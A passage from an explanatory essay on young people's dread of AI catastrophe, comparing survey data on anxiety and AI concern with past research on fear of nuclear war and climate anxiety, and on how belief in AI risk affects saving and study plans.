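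Some of these figures are less reliable than they look. Officials moved part of the drug use and health survey online in 2020, so its figures from before and after can't be compared exactly, although the share with major depression had already reached nearly 16% in 2019. The Trump administration laid off the survey's entire 17-member team last year. Critics of the CDC's 2025 results say key data are missing (Wise, 2026, *CDC Teen Depression Report Shows Drops. Key Data Is Missing*). The Healthy Minds researchers rely on colleges to volunteer, and a different mix of colleges could move the result by a point or two.

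State surveys make the fall easier to believe. About a quarter of Vermont high school students reported recent poor mental health in 2025, down from a third in 2023, according to the Vermont Department of Health's *New Data Shows Promising Trends in Youth Mental Health and Substance Use* (2026). The change was smaller among 15- and 16-year-olds in Washington State. The Athena Forum's *2025 Healthy Youth Survey results point to steady course* reports that 29% felt anxious, down from 31%, and nearly 26% had depressive feelings, down from about 30%.

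The improvement is probably real, but it began from a very bad starting point and is far from complete. Nearly 20% of American adolescents had moderate or severe anxiety symptoms in the two weeks before the 2025 survey, compared with about 7% of adults, and college students are still well above their 2015–16 levels.

### The dispute over the 2010s

Chatbots can't explain the rise in distress during the 2010s, because OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until November 2022. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames smartphones and social media. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024) he argues that between about 2010 and 2015 they displaced much of the time teenagers had spent sleeping, playing and seeing friends, and that girls suffered most because they used social media more. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents and technology, disagreed in a review of the book for *Nature*.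 She argued that researchers looking for large effects of social media have mostly found small or mixed ones, and that teenagers who are already struggling tend to use it more. Greenwood (2026) notes in *People Are Getting Worse at Handling Uncertainty* that other researchers point to economic hardship, or to greater awareness of mental illness, which could lead people to report more of it.

The dispute bears on AI dread because the phones that may have made teenagers anxious also expose them to warnings that AI will kill them. If Haidt is right, heavy phone use could make teenagers both more anxious and more afraid of AI, without either feeling causing the other. If Odgers is right, anxious teenagers may spend more time online and so see more of these warnings. In both cases, a survey would find that anxiety and AI dread are correlated.

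### Concern about AI, by age

Every year since 2021, Pew has asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the answers by age. This is the share of each age group who were more concerned than excited.

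| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Every age group became more concerned between 2022 and 2023, by 13 to 16 points. ChatGPT came out only about two weeks before the 2022 survey, and the first wave of public warnings about extinction came between the two surveys. Temperament doesn't change that fast in four age groups at once, so people must have been reacting to something they had seen or heard. They may have reacted to good evidence, alarming headlines or one another, but the table doesn't show which.

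After 2023, concern rose by another 13 points among under-30s and by 3 among people aged 30 to 49, but fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64 and by 2 among the oldest group. One year's change in a single age group could be off by several points, but the overall divergence is too large for chance. Since older people lived through the same news about AI, the later rise among under-30s needs a cause that affected young people in particular.

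Expected job losses are the obvious candidate for explaining why young people stand out on concern. Between 2024 and 2026, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose by 12 points among under-30s, 8 among people aged 30 to 49, 3 among those aged 50 to 64 and 5 among those 65 and older. McClain and Park don't show that one caused the other, but someone looking for a first job has more reason to worry about job losses than someone about to retire.

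Pew asked about AI in daily life, not catastrophe, so the 55% doesn't measure dread of AI. "Daily life" points people towards chatbots and job applications, and a student who enjoys using AI might answer "equally" despite fearing extinction. The answers also compare concern with excitement, so someone whose concern hasn't changed since 2021 will move into the "more concerned" group if she has stopped being excited. Among under-30s, the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 25% to 11% over the five years. Part of the rise in the "more concerned" share could reflect boredom or disappointment.

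### When distress falls and concern rises

In 2021 and 2022, distress was at or near its peak in the American surveys, yet under-30s were the least concerned about AI of any age group. By 2026, students' mental health had improved, but a majority of under-30s were more concerned than excited about AI. If a more anxious generation worried more about AI, as a simple version of the general-anxiety explanation holds, concern would have been high in 2021 and 2022 and fallen as distress eased.

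The trends also don't suggest that fear of AI has made large numbers of young people ill. If it had, anxiety and depression should have risen after 2022, or at least stopped falling.

General anxiety could still explain which young people dread AI, even if it doesn't explain why their number has changed. Suppose that 37 of every 100 young people were anxious at the peak and 30 are now, and that only anxious people dread AI. If a tenth of the anxious people dreaded AI at the peak, when hardly anyone talked about it, and half do now, the number who dread it has risen from about 4 to 15 although anxiety has fallen. Everyone who dreads AI in this example is anxious, but the increase came entirely from the attention AI has received. People who say that the anxious have simply found a new topic mean something like this. They may be right, but then neither the recent fall in anxiety nor its rise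 in the 2010s is evidence for their view.

The recovery from the pandemic could also hide a small harmful effect of AI dread, since distress might have fallen faster without AI. LAist's *College students report better mental health* (2025) describes 2022 as the height of the pandemic's negative effects on students. When asked for their main reason to expect harm, a little under 2% of the teenagers in Pew's survey cited AI as a threat. If a similar share of college students would give that answer, and all of those students had become anxious solely because of AI, the share of students with anxiety would be only 2 points higher. That share fell by 2 points last year alone. No national survey could separate an effect of that size from everything else affecting students in those years, though it would matter a great deal to those who became anxious.

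The mental-health surveys also end too early to show any effect of the September 2026 warnings. The newest Healthy Minds figures cover the academic year that ended last summer, and the data from both federal surveys end in 2025.

### Two national lines and one person

National percentages don't show whether the people who are anxious are also the ones concerned about AI. Suppose that 30 out of 100 young adults have anxiety symptoms and 55 are more concerned than excited about AI, which are roughly the latest figures. Those totals would be the same whether the 55 included all 30 anxious people and 25 of the other 70 (36%), or none of the anxious people and 55 of the other 70 (79%).

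Even if a survey measured both things in the same people, the differences between those people might not show how any one of them changes. Fast typists generally make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but a typist who speeds up makes more mistakes. Someone who had only compared typists with each other would wrongly advise her to type faster to make fewer mistakes.

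Three patterns could hold at once. Nationally, concern about AI has risen as distress has fallen. People with more anxious temperaments seem to be slightly more afraid of AI, judging by the weak correlations found so far. And a young person's anxiety may rise in the weeks when they read most about extinction. Researchers could test this last pattern by asking several hundred young people about their worries every fortnight, then comparing each person's bad weeks with their good ones. The national surveys can't test it, however many students take part, because each one samples different students.

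### Less able to bear not knowing

A change in how young people handle uncertainty could connect general anxiety to AI more closely than the overall level of distress does. In 1994, a team of Canadian psychologists proposed that intolerance of uncertainty, rather than any particular fear, drives people to worry a lot, van Baar explains in *How uncertainty-tolerant are you?*. They wrote a questionnaire to measure it, with statements such as "I can't stand being taken by surprise".

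Jeroen van Baar, an epidemiology researcher at Boston University, and his colleagues published a study of the trend in *JAMA Psychiatry* on 18 November 2026. They combined 137 earlier studies in which 37,298 undergraduates in the United States and Canada filled in the questionnaire between 1992 and 2023. The students' average age was 20, and 70% were women. Psychiatric News' *College Undergraduates Have Less Tolerance for Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the average score on the full version, which runs from 27 to 135, rose by 20.4 points over the period. On a shorter version, which runs from 12 to 60, it rose by 10.2.

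Scores rose three times as fast from 2012 onwards as before. If the pace was steady within each period, they rose about 8 points in the first twenty years and about 13 in the next eleven. In an earlier draft, van Baar and his colleagues put the total change at about one standard deviation. If scores follow a normal distribution, that would mean about 84% of recent students find uncertainty harder to bear than the average student did in the early 1990s. Van Baar knows of no other personality trait that has shifted so far in a few decades, and wonders whether this one is a trait.

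Smartphones are one suggested cause, because they let people check almost anything immediately and so give them little practice at waiting to find out. Van Baar offers this as a conjecture that would explain how phones made people anxious, as Haidt claims they did, but says nobody knows what caused the trend. Another possible cause is that students' lives have become less predictable. A graduate who faces a bad job market and high rents has more reason to agree with "I always want to know what the future has in store for me", even if she is no worse than her parents were at coping with the same amount of uncertainty.

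*Psychiatric News* takes the study as evidence that anxiety hasn't risen only because people are more aware of mental illness. That seems partly right. A student who agrees that she hates surprises isn't reporting a symptom, so knowing more about diagnoses shouldn't affect her answer much. But a generation used to talking about its feelings might agree more readily with any statement of this kind. The 137 studies also relied on whichever students happened to take part, mostly women, and left out young people who never went to college.

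If the trend is real, it could lead to AI dread fairly directly. Suppose two students read how widely experts' estimates of AI catastrophe differ. One shrugs it off because nobody knows. The other is more upset by the wide range than she would have been by a firm 10%, so she keeps reading, and each new article adds another estimate. *When Not Knowing is the Hardest Part* (MacDonald, 2026) describes the same habit in a therapist's everyday cases, such as a person who feels brief relief when a friend says a text message sounded fine, then wants to ask again.

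Researchers could test whether intolerance of uncertainty contributes to distress about AI risk by giving half of a group of students an accurate article that stresses a typical expert estimate, and the other half an equally accurate one that stresses how far experts disagree. If it does contribute, students who score high on intolerance of uncertainty should be much more distressed by the article on disagreement, while the choice of article should make little difference to other students. The nearest existing research is *Student Wellbeing and Labor Market Disruption*, which covers worry about jobs rather than catastrophe. Its survey of 70 college students is too small to provide more than a hint. Students who worried more about AI tended to have more symptoms of depression and anxiety, but the link was no longer statistically significant in a fuller analysis that took account of intolerance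 of uncertainty.

Intolerance of uncertainty may be a result of anxiety as well as a cause. *Bidirectional relationships between intolerance of uncertainty and generalized anxiety among adolescents* (2025) points to each influencing the other over time. There is some evidence that it causes distress, because people feel better when they learn to tolerate uncertainty. Van Baar cites an analysis of 26 studies in which therapies targeting intolerance of uncertainty reduced worry and other symptoms of anxiety. A course lasting less than half an hour raised young adults' tolerance of uncertainty and benefited their mental health a month later, according to University of New South Wales researchers quoted in HealthDay's *Anxious, depressed about an uncertain world?*. Such a course might help a student who dreads AI, whatever the real risk, because it wouldn't involve telling her that AI is safe.

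The timing doesn't fit a simple explanation here either. Students' intolerance of uncertainty had been rising for decades by 2021, when under-30s were the age group least concerned about AI. Van Baar's data end in 2023, just before young people's concern began to diverge from older people's, and nobody has shown whether intolerance of uncertainty kept rising after that or fell along with depression and anxiety. At most, it left many young people prone to being badly upset when AI later made their future uncertain.

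### Anxious people who ask AI questions

An analysis from this September, led by Yusen Zhai of the University of Florida, covered nearly 100,000 young adults surveyed in 2023 and 2024. About 52% of those who had asked a chatbot about their health screened positive for anxiety, compared with about 43% of those who hadn't. The direction of this link is easy to get wrong. The study concerns asking AI about health, not fear of AI, so it isn't evidence that AI frightens young people.

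According to University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression*, anxious people may turn to a chatbot as a first step towards help, and repeatedly asking it for reassurance may feed their worry. Zhai doesn't claim that chatbots make people anxious. Being ill could also lead someone both to feel anxious and to ask about symptoms. With nearly 100,000 people, chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference, but a larger sample wouldn't show whether the anxiety or the chatbot use came first.

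## What research on fear of nuclear war and climate change found

Nobody has followed the same young people for years to see whether anxiety or dread of AI came first. A Finnish team did this for fear of nuclear war, and psychologists have surveyed well over 100,000 people about climate anxiety. Both groups wanted to know whether frightened people were responding to a danger or were just anxious. There is much more data on climate than on nuclear war. Kause (2026) mapped the research on beliefs and feelings about nuclear weapons and found renewed interest but only limited progress beyond "occasional, scattered, one-off studies".

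### Teenagers and the bomb

The best American figures come from Monitoring the Future, a yearly survey of high school seniors that covers many subjects. Between 16,662 and 18,924 students took part each spring from 1976 to 1982. Beardslee (1986), in *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War*, reports that the share of boys who said they often worried about the chance of nuclear war rose from 7% in 1976 to 31% in 1982. Over the same period, the share of students who agreed that "nuclear or biological annihilation" would probably be the fate of all mankind within their lifetime rose from 23% to 35% among boys and from 20% to 36% among girls.

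U.S.-Soviet relations grew much worse in those years, so the students were probably reacting to events. But the share of boys who often worried grew more than fourfold, while the share who expected annihilation rose by only half. Many of them already believed in the danger, and perhaps the arms race made it easier to picture.

More than a third of the class of 1982 therefore expected humanity to be wiped out, a larger share than the 27% of voters who told The Argument's pollsters this summer that extinction from AI was likely. The questions and age groups differ, but AI clearly isn't the first technology that a large minority of Americans have expected to kill everyone. Fewer students expected to die themselves. In *Adolescents and nuclear arms issues*, a survey of 10,720 high school students in New Jersey, half expected a major nuclear blast, a quarter expected a nuclear war involving the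 United States, and a fifth expected to die in a blast.

### Whether adults suggested the fear

Critics at the time thought adults had made children afraid of nuclear war. According to The Harvard Crimson (1984), psychiatrists studying the subject believed that evidence of harm to children would move people to oppose nuclear weapons. Commentary, a conservative magazine, cited Joseph Adelson and Chester Finn's view that the studies were mostly amateurish and political, and warned that treating children for this fear might give it to them. Crisis Magazine blamed the nuclear freeze movement, which campaigned against building new weapons.

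William Beardslee and John Mack gave questionnaires to 1,143 students between 1978 and 1980, and asked only about nuclear matters. Beardslee accepts that the students knew what the researchers were interested in, which may have affected their answers. Prompting made a large difference in other surveys. When John Goldenring and Ronald Doctor listed nuclear war among 20 possible worries for students in California, 58% said they were worried or very worried about it. When another team asked 356 Chicago students a general question about the world's problems, only about a fifth mentioned nuclear war or nuclear energy. Pew found a similar gap in teenagers' answers about AI.

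Prompting can't explain all of the reported fear. In a Finnish survey mostly about health, 81% of 6,851 people aged 12 to 18 named war when asked for their three main fears in their own words. In Toronto, 51% of more than a thousand students brought up war and peace, also in their own words. Leading questions can't explain the rise among American high school seniors either, because the question was the same every year.

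The psychiatrist Robert Coles interviewed children several times each and concluded that the deeply worried ones nearly all had upper-class parents in the anti-nuclear movement, and that some children might be pretending. But he didn't say how many children he had interviewed or how he had chosen them, and his conclusion conflicts with the large surveys. In 1982, 46% of black seniors expected annihilation, compared with 34% of white seniors, and students who weren't planning to go to college were more pessimistic than those who were. Half of the Californian students had never talked to their parents about nuclear war. They had learned about it mainly from television, school and newspapers, so adults may well have spread the fear, but activist parents can't have been the main source.

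### Concern and despair

The teenagers who worried most about nuclear war were often doing well. Goldenring and Doctor surveyed 913 Californians aged 11 to 19 in May 1983. The most worried scored better on self-esteem and adjustment, talked more with their parents about nuclear war, and were more hopeful that people could prevent it. The results were the same in a sample of 250 suburban students. In Toronto, students who felt afraid almost every day were more likely to think they could influence politics. Students who said they had no fear expressed the most helplessness.

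Rudoy, Reznikoff and Geisinger (1987) surveyed 270 adolescents in the American Midwest for *The psychosocial impact and developmental implications of the threat of nuclear war*. Those who felt most threatened by nuclear war were more pessimistic about both the world's future and their own.

The Monitoring the Future data suggest how both results could be right. *Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors* combined survey questions into separate measures of concern about nuclear war and despair over it, and found a very low correlation between them. Concerned students were more interested in government, cared more about other social problems and had more faith in their own political influence. Despairing students had lower self-esteem, felt alienated from politics, got into more trouble and had poorer mental health. The paper concludes that "nuclear anxiety" is too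 muddled an idea to be useful unless researchers separate concern from despair.

The term "AI anxiety" also covers different groups of people. A pollster who asks teenagers whether they are concerned about AI and human survival may count both those who are engaged in school life and those who have given up on school. If researchers combined the two groups, they could largely hide a link between despair and poor mental health.

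In *High school seniors and the nuclear threat 1975-1984*, Diamond and Jerald Bachman, who helped run the Monitoring the Future survey, looked at how young people coped with the threat of nuclear war. The paper's summary reports that they tended to decide nuclear war wasn't an imminent problem rather than become fatalistic. This way of coping is harder for a student who believes the AI researchers now warning of catastrophe by 2030.

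### Five years in Finland

Surveys taken at one time couldn't show whether fear of nuclear war led to poor mental health. For *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders* (2004), Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues gave questionnaires to students at ten Finnish high schools in the six weeks before the Gulf War began in January 1991. They asked how often the students had feared nuclear war in the past four weeks, and measured trait anxiety, depressive tendencies, self-esteem and recent life events, among other things.

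In 1995 they sent the students the General Health Questionnaire, a screening test for recent distress such as strain, low mood and sleeplessness from worry. They left out 23 people who had used mental health services in 1991 or earlier, because their mental health problems might have come before the fear. The final sample was 626 people, whose average age at the start of the study was almost 17. The percentages below were calculated from the published counts.

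| Fear of nuclear war in 1990–91 | People | Probable mental disorder in 1995 | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 262 | 24% | 1 (comparison group) |
| Less than once a week | 223 | 32% | 1.35 (0.88–2.05) |
| Once a week or more | 141 | 42% | 2.01 (1.26–3.21) |

The odds ratio compares the odds of a probable disorder in each group with the odds among people who never feared nuclear war. Poikolainen and colleagues call the result for the most fearful group a twofold risk, which slightly overstates it because odds ratios exaggerate differences in risk when an outcome is common. Before any adjustment, the 42% is about 1.7 times the 24%.

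The link between weekly fear and a probable disorder five years later hardly changed when the researchers controlled for trait anxiety and for immature ways of handling stress, such as denial and acting out. The odds ratio fell from 2.27 to 2.01. If the fear had been nothing more than general anxiety, the link should have almost vanished. Trait anxiety was still the stronger predictor, with 51% of the most anxious students having a probable disorder, compared with 13% of the least anxious.

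Poikolainen and colleagues allow that fear of nuclear war may only have been a sign of some underlying vulnerability, so the study doesn't prove that the fear made people ill. They didn't use the General Health Questionnaire in 1990, so some students may already have been distressed without seeking treatment. Fewer than half of the original students agreed to a follow-up, although those who declined were similar on nearly every measure. A "probable disorder" meant a score of 5 or more on a 36-question test, so it could be fairly mild.

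Even taken at face value, the results would be only modestly alarming. Of the students who had feared nuclear war every week, 58% had no probable disorder in 1995, and 70% of the people with a probable disorder had not feared nuclear war that often.

More recent surveys have used the GAD-7. *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)*, a survey of Czech university students after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, found that those with more fear of nuclear war had higher GAD-7 and depression scores. Their fear was only weakly related to how often they followed news of the war. *Fear of war and mental health in Germany* (Hajek, Kretzler and König, 2022), a survey of 3,091 adults in March 2022, found that those who feared nuclear war more were more likely to have probable depression (odds ratio 1.22). Both surveys questioned people only once, so neither shows whether the fear or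 the symptoms came first.

### Ten thousand young people and the climate

The best-known survey of climate anxiety, reported in *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021), covered 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in May and June 2021, with 1,000 in each of ten countries, including Finland and Nigeria. Participants came from online panels and didn't know the topic before they started, so the sample shouldn't contain too many climate activists. In all, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, 56% said it made them think humanity is doomed, and 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily life.

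The 56% who said yes to "Humanity is doomed" did not necessarily expect extinction, though the figure is often quoted as if they did. The questionnaire, which Hickman and colleagues have published, listed the statement as one of seven thoughts, with the choices yes, no and prefer not to say. A yes could mean anything from a literal prediction to an expression of dismay. In India, 74% said yes to "doomed" and 46% said yes when asked whether climate change made them feel optimistic, so at least a fifth of the Indian participants said yes to both. Some people say yes to whatever a questionnaire offers, and others may use "doomed" loosely.

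The 45% is also hard to interpret. A single yes-or-no question covered any negative effect on eating, concentration, work, school, sleep, time in nature, play, fun or relationships. Someone who no longer enjoyed a beach because of the plastic on it and someone who hadn't slept properly for months could both truthfully say yes. The share answering yes ranged from about a quarter in the United States to about three-quarters in India and the Philippines. Some of that gap must reflect typhoons and heat, but some may also reflect differences in how readily people say yes. Across the whole sample, people who felt more reassured by governments were slightly more likely to report harm to their daily life (a correlation of 0.21), which is hard to explain except by differences between countries or a tendency to answer yes.

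Avaaz, a campaign group, paid for the survey but had no part in the analysis. Hickman and colleagues acknowledge that they included no measure of mental health, so they couldn't tell whether climate anxiety makes people ill or whether people who are already ill have more of it. A 2021 paper, quoted by European Science-Media Hub (2022), had already suggested that strong worry about climate change might be no more than "a manifestation of poor mental health".

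### Climate anxiety and general anxiety

Rana, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta‐analysis on the relationship of eco‐emotions*, give the best estimate of how far eco-anxiety and general anxiety overlap in young adults. Eco-anxiety here means distress about climate change and other environmental damage. They combined 33 studies with 14,692 participants, mostly students aged 18 to 29, and found a correlation of 0.34 between the two. The correlation varied considerably across studies, and they expect it to fall between 0.06 and 0.57 in most similar populations. The correlation between eco-anxiety and depression was 0.29, but only 0.18 after a correction for studies that researchers may have left unpublished because they found little.

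General anxiety and eco-anxiety correlate at 0.34, which means that general anxiety accounts for about 12% of the variance in eco-anxiety, and about 61% of the more eco-anxious half would also be in the more anxious half. Fear of AI has weaker correlations, of about 0.2, with temperament and existential concern. The difference may be partly because one of the main eco-anxiety questionnaires uses the same two-week period and answer choices as the GAD-7. A questionnaire on AI dread in the same format might well produce a correlation near 0.34 too.

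An earlier and larger meta-analysis, led by Clara Kühner of Leipzig University, covered 94 studies of adults, with about 170,000 participants in 27 countries. Dunne (2025), in *What is ‘climate anxiety’?*, reports that being young or female, and taking action on the climate, were linked to climate anxiety even after accounting for general anxiety. Kühner told Dunne this means that the two kinds of anxiety are distinct, not that generally anxious people are also more anxious about the climate. The second part of her claim goes too far, since Rana and colleagues found that generally anxious young adults do tend to be more eco-anxious, but the two can be distinct and still correlated.

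Climate anxiety was also closely associated with believing that climate change is a real threat and that scientists agree about it, according to idw's *Women and young people particularly concerned about climate change* (2025), a press release on Kühner's study. If climate anxiety were only general anxiety attached to a popular topic, beliefs about scientific agreement shouldn't make much difference. The role of knowledge is still unclear after 94 studies.

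### Worry and impairment

Someone can worry a great deal about the climate and still live normally. In Hickman and colleagues' survey, how worried people were correlated only weakly (0.22) with whether their feelings harmed their daily life. *Climate Anxiety in Aotearoa Adolescents*, a study of 260 university students and 131 high school students in New Zealand, found that negative emotions about the climate were frequent but impairment was low. In an Australian study that followed adolescents over time, summarised in NAAEE's *Most adolescents experience climate worry*, worry could go with more engagement in society but also with greater depression.

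Based on results like these, some psychologists distinguish climate worry, which can lead people to act, from climate anxiety, which impairs them. The distinction is useful, but the two can overlap. *The relationships among nature connectedness, climate anxiety, climate action, climate knowledge* used a climate anxiety scale made up entirely of questions about impairment. People with higher scores had more depression, anxiety and stress, but they also took part in more collective action, such as protests. Scores had a correlation of 0.46 with collective action and only 0.13 with individual action. People impaired by anxiety can still act, and activism may also expose people to more distressing news.

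Feeling able to help doesn't reliably calm people. *Psychological responses, mental health, and sense of agency*, a study of young people in the UK, found that those who felt more able to do something about climate change were more distressed by it. Finnish teenagers in the 1980s who were confident they could help prevent war were also more anxious about it than those who saw no possibility of change. Perhaps people who feel responsible find it harder to put a danger out of their minds.

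Researchers also disagree about what climate anxiety is. *Limited consensus on what climate anxiety is* compared the content of 12 questionnaires and found limited agreement among them. A questionnaire on AI dread could partly avoid this problem by scoring worry and impairment separately.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Fear of a particular danger can overlap with general anxiety and still be about that danger. A correlation of 0.34 between worry about climate change and general anxiety is no reason to doubt that the climate is warming. A similar correlation for dread of AI would not be evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

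Kühner calls climate anxiety "a normal healthy reaction to an actual threat", and she can say so because scientists agree on the threat. Rana and colleagues quote the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, as stating that human activities have "unequivocally caused global warming". AI researchers have no comparable agreement about catastrophe. The comparison with climate anxiety therefore can't show that AI dread is as well founded, and a therapist can't simply tell a student frightened of AI that the fear is a healthy reaction to an actual threat.

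But scientists agree only about the warming and its cause. Their consensus supports young people's expectations of worse floods and heatwaves, but expecting human extinction goes well beyond it. Some experts take the risk of extinction from AI more seriously. Toby Ord, for example, thinks an existential catastrophe from AI is about a hundred times as likely as one from climate change. So climate anxiety in general has much better scientific support than AI dread, but the belief that climate change will end humanity may have less.

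Unlike the AI systems people fear, nuclear weapons had existed for decades by the 1980s. Two had destroyed cities, and everyone knew roughly how they would kill people. The main uncertainty was whether anyone would launch them. With AI, experts also disagree about whether anyone will build a system capable of taking over, and about what it would do. In other respects, nuclear war is the closer comparison. Beardslee described a threat that divided experts, lay outside teenagers' experience and was overwhelming in scale, a description that also fits AI catastrophe fairly well.

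### The war that did not come

Humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence against fears of catastrophe than it seems. People sometimes use it to reassure frightened students, pointing out that their parents' generation expected to die in a nuclear war and didn't.

Suppose that since 1982 the chance of a nuclear war had been 1% a year. The chance of getting through the next 44 years without one would then be 0.99 to the power of 44, or about 64%. If the yearly chance had been 0.1%, it would be about 96%. Someone who thought these two rates equally likely in 1982 should now put about 60% on the lower one, which is not much of a change. Yet 1% a year adds up to about 45% over sixty years, so a senior who believed in that rate would have been close to agreeing that war would "probably" come in her lifetime. (She is about 62 now, so her lifetime isn't over.)

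The years of peace are much stronger evidence against higher estimates. If the risk were 5% a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for 44 years would be only about 10%. Teenagers who thought the bombs would fall any day were almost certainly wrong about the odds. Many were probably also wrong to equate nuclear war with the end of humanity, since a large war might well leave survivors.

Other evidence suggests that the danger was real. In September 1983, four months after Goldenring and Doctor's survey, a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported that American missiles were coming, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Fear of nuclear war was warranted, even if some people felt too much of it. The danger has not passed, and Kause quotes a United Nations warning from 2022 of "a time of nuclear danger not seen since the height of the cold war".

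Fear may even have helped prevent nuclear war. Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, left him greatly depressed, and in 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that abolished a whole class of missiles. Historians can disagree about how much public fear helped prevent war, but if it helped at all, the absence of war can't simply be taken as proof that the fear was mistaken.

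A good record is even less reassuring about extinction, because people who are alive to check it will always find that humanity has survived so far, whether the risk was large or small.

The argument from failed predictions does count against certainty. Many people have been sure that the world would end by a particular date, and everyone whose date has passed was wrong. A student who is certain that AI will kill everyone by 2030 should take that record seriously and ask what she knows that they didn't. If she instead puts the chance at 10%, she can accept the whole record without changing her estimate, because something with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen.

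## Whether young people act as if they believed it

A student who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 10% still has to plan for the 90% chance that there won't be one. But if she means the number seriously, it should make some difference to her plans, just as a driver who believes there is ice on the road slows down. She can tell a pollster that she is very concerned without giving anything up, but leaving university would be a large sacrifice. Young people's behaviour is therefore further evidence of which of them mean what they say.

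### How much a believer should change

The 20-year-old who accepts a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years, or about 1% a year, might choose a shorter degree, save less for old age, look for work that reduces the danger, hesitate to have children, and vote for politicians who promise to regulate AI. But a 10% risk justifies little change in most of these decisions.

If a student's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe is 1% a year, she has about a 4% chance of dying in one during a four-year degree. People still enrol even though roughly a third of Americans who start such a degree don't finish within six years, for ordinary reasons.

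A simple model gives the effect on saving. Divide her adult life into two equal halves, with work in the first and retirement in the second. Ignore interest, and assume that each doubling of her spending makes her better off by the same amount. If *s* is the chance that she lives to retire, she does best to save this share of her income:

*s* / (1 + *s*)

With no risk of catastrophe, she should save 50%. A 10% risk lowers that to 47%, a 50% risk to 33%, and an 80% risk to 17%. Even at 80%, when she expects to die, she should save about a third as much as she would with no risk, because she will badly need the money if she survives.

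People who take the risk seriously make the same argument without the algebra. Last month, Annapurna (2026) asked LessWrong, a forum whose members have discussed AI risk for years, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* The first two people to reply argued against stopping. One was trying to be more careful with money than before, and pointed out that someone with an 80% chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the other 20%.

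Nate Soares, a former Google engineer, hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade and thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left (Gioino, 2026). In the simple model, even odds would justify saving only a third less. He may have other reasons, such as expecting money to matter little to anyone who survives the arrival of superintelligence. Acting early also has a cost. Someone who skipped saving $10,000 a year for the past decade would now have about $126,000 less in savings, assuming 5% interest.

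The belief could reasonably lead one couple to decide against having children and another to have them sooner. Around 1900, roughly one in five American children died before age five, and people had children anyway, though they had less choice than couples have now.

Two other things weaken the link between belief and action. One student can do very little about AI, so she may reasonably get on with her life. People also put off acting on beliefs they certainly hold. For example, at least half of American adults have no will, even though hardly any of them doubt that they will die.

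Ordinary plans are therefore good evidence against a belief that AI will probably kill everyone within a few years, but almost no evidence against a belief that it has a 10% chance of doing so. People can also change their plans more than their beliefs justify. Owen stopped applying for internships, even though his own 10% estimate leaves a 90% chance that an internship would be useful. His estimate doesn't explain why he gave up, but anxiety or depression might.

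### Saving and buying a home

Most young Americans seem to be planning for a long life. In the Axios poll of 1,075 people aged 18 to 34 this summer, more than half called home ownership a top goal. Only about half expected to own a home within ten years, but the poll's other results on rent, jobs and the economy are enough to explain their doubt.

Cameron (2026), in *Why Gen Z’s wealth-building future could be threatened by AI*, reports that members of Generation Z started building wealth at 19 on average, compared with 25 for millennials and 29 for Generation X. These figures show that some young people are saving, but the comparison makes them look more prudent than they are because the average leaves out everyone in Generation Z who will start later.

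Cameron also cites an October report from the pension company TIAA, in which 51% of Generation Z called AI in the workplace a threat to their retirement plans, compared with 40% of all those surveyed. The question was about AI at work, so most of them presumably expect to be alive at 70 and fear having too little money then, rather than fearing that AI will kill them before they retire.

### Students who left

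Journalists have named very few students who changed their plans because they feared that AI would cause human extinction. The clearest case is Alice Blair, who enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2023 and later left. She told Forbes, "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, or AI that at least matches human intelligence. Landymore reports in *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* that she expected human extinction in a large majority of scenarios, became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, and had no plans to return.

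Her choice fits her belief. Given her estimate of the danger, a degree that pays off over forty years loses much of its value, and she found work that might reduce that danger. But the United States has more than 15 million undergraduates, so even if journalists missed a hundred students like her for every one they found, such students would be far too rare to show up in a survey.

Leaving university also doesn't reveal a student's motive. In the same article, Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who had worked with the university's AI safety club, gave a different reason for leaving early: if AI is going to automate someone's career by the end of the decade, each year at college is a year less of that career. Other students drop out to join AI start-ups, which they would probably not do if they expected to die before their shares gained any value.

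A larger number of students have turned towards AI safety without leaving university. By mid-2023 there were AI safety groups on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe, according to *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (Anchorage Daily News, 2023). The groups taught machine learning and helped members find jobs in the field, and many of their leaders received money from a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker. A student might have joined out of conviction, for the career help, or because her friends had.

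The best-documented personal sacrifices are by people already working in the industry. Jacob Coxon, who is young but not a student, explained his resignation from Anthropic to TIME in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026). Fortune (2026) counted his departure as at least the fifth notable exit or mass statement over safety at leading AI companies since 2023. Five such events in about three years, several involving people well into their careers, aren't enough to show what a generation believes.

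### Changing plans for fear of unemployment

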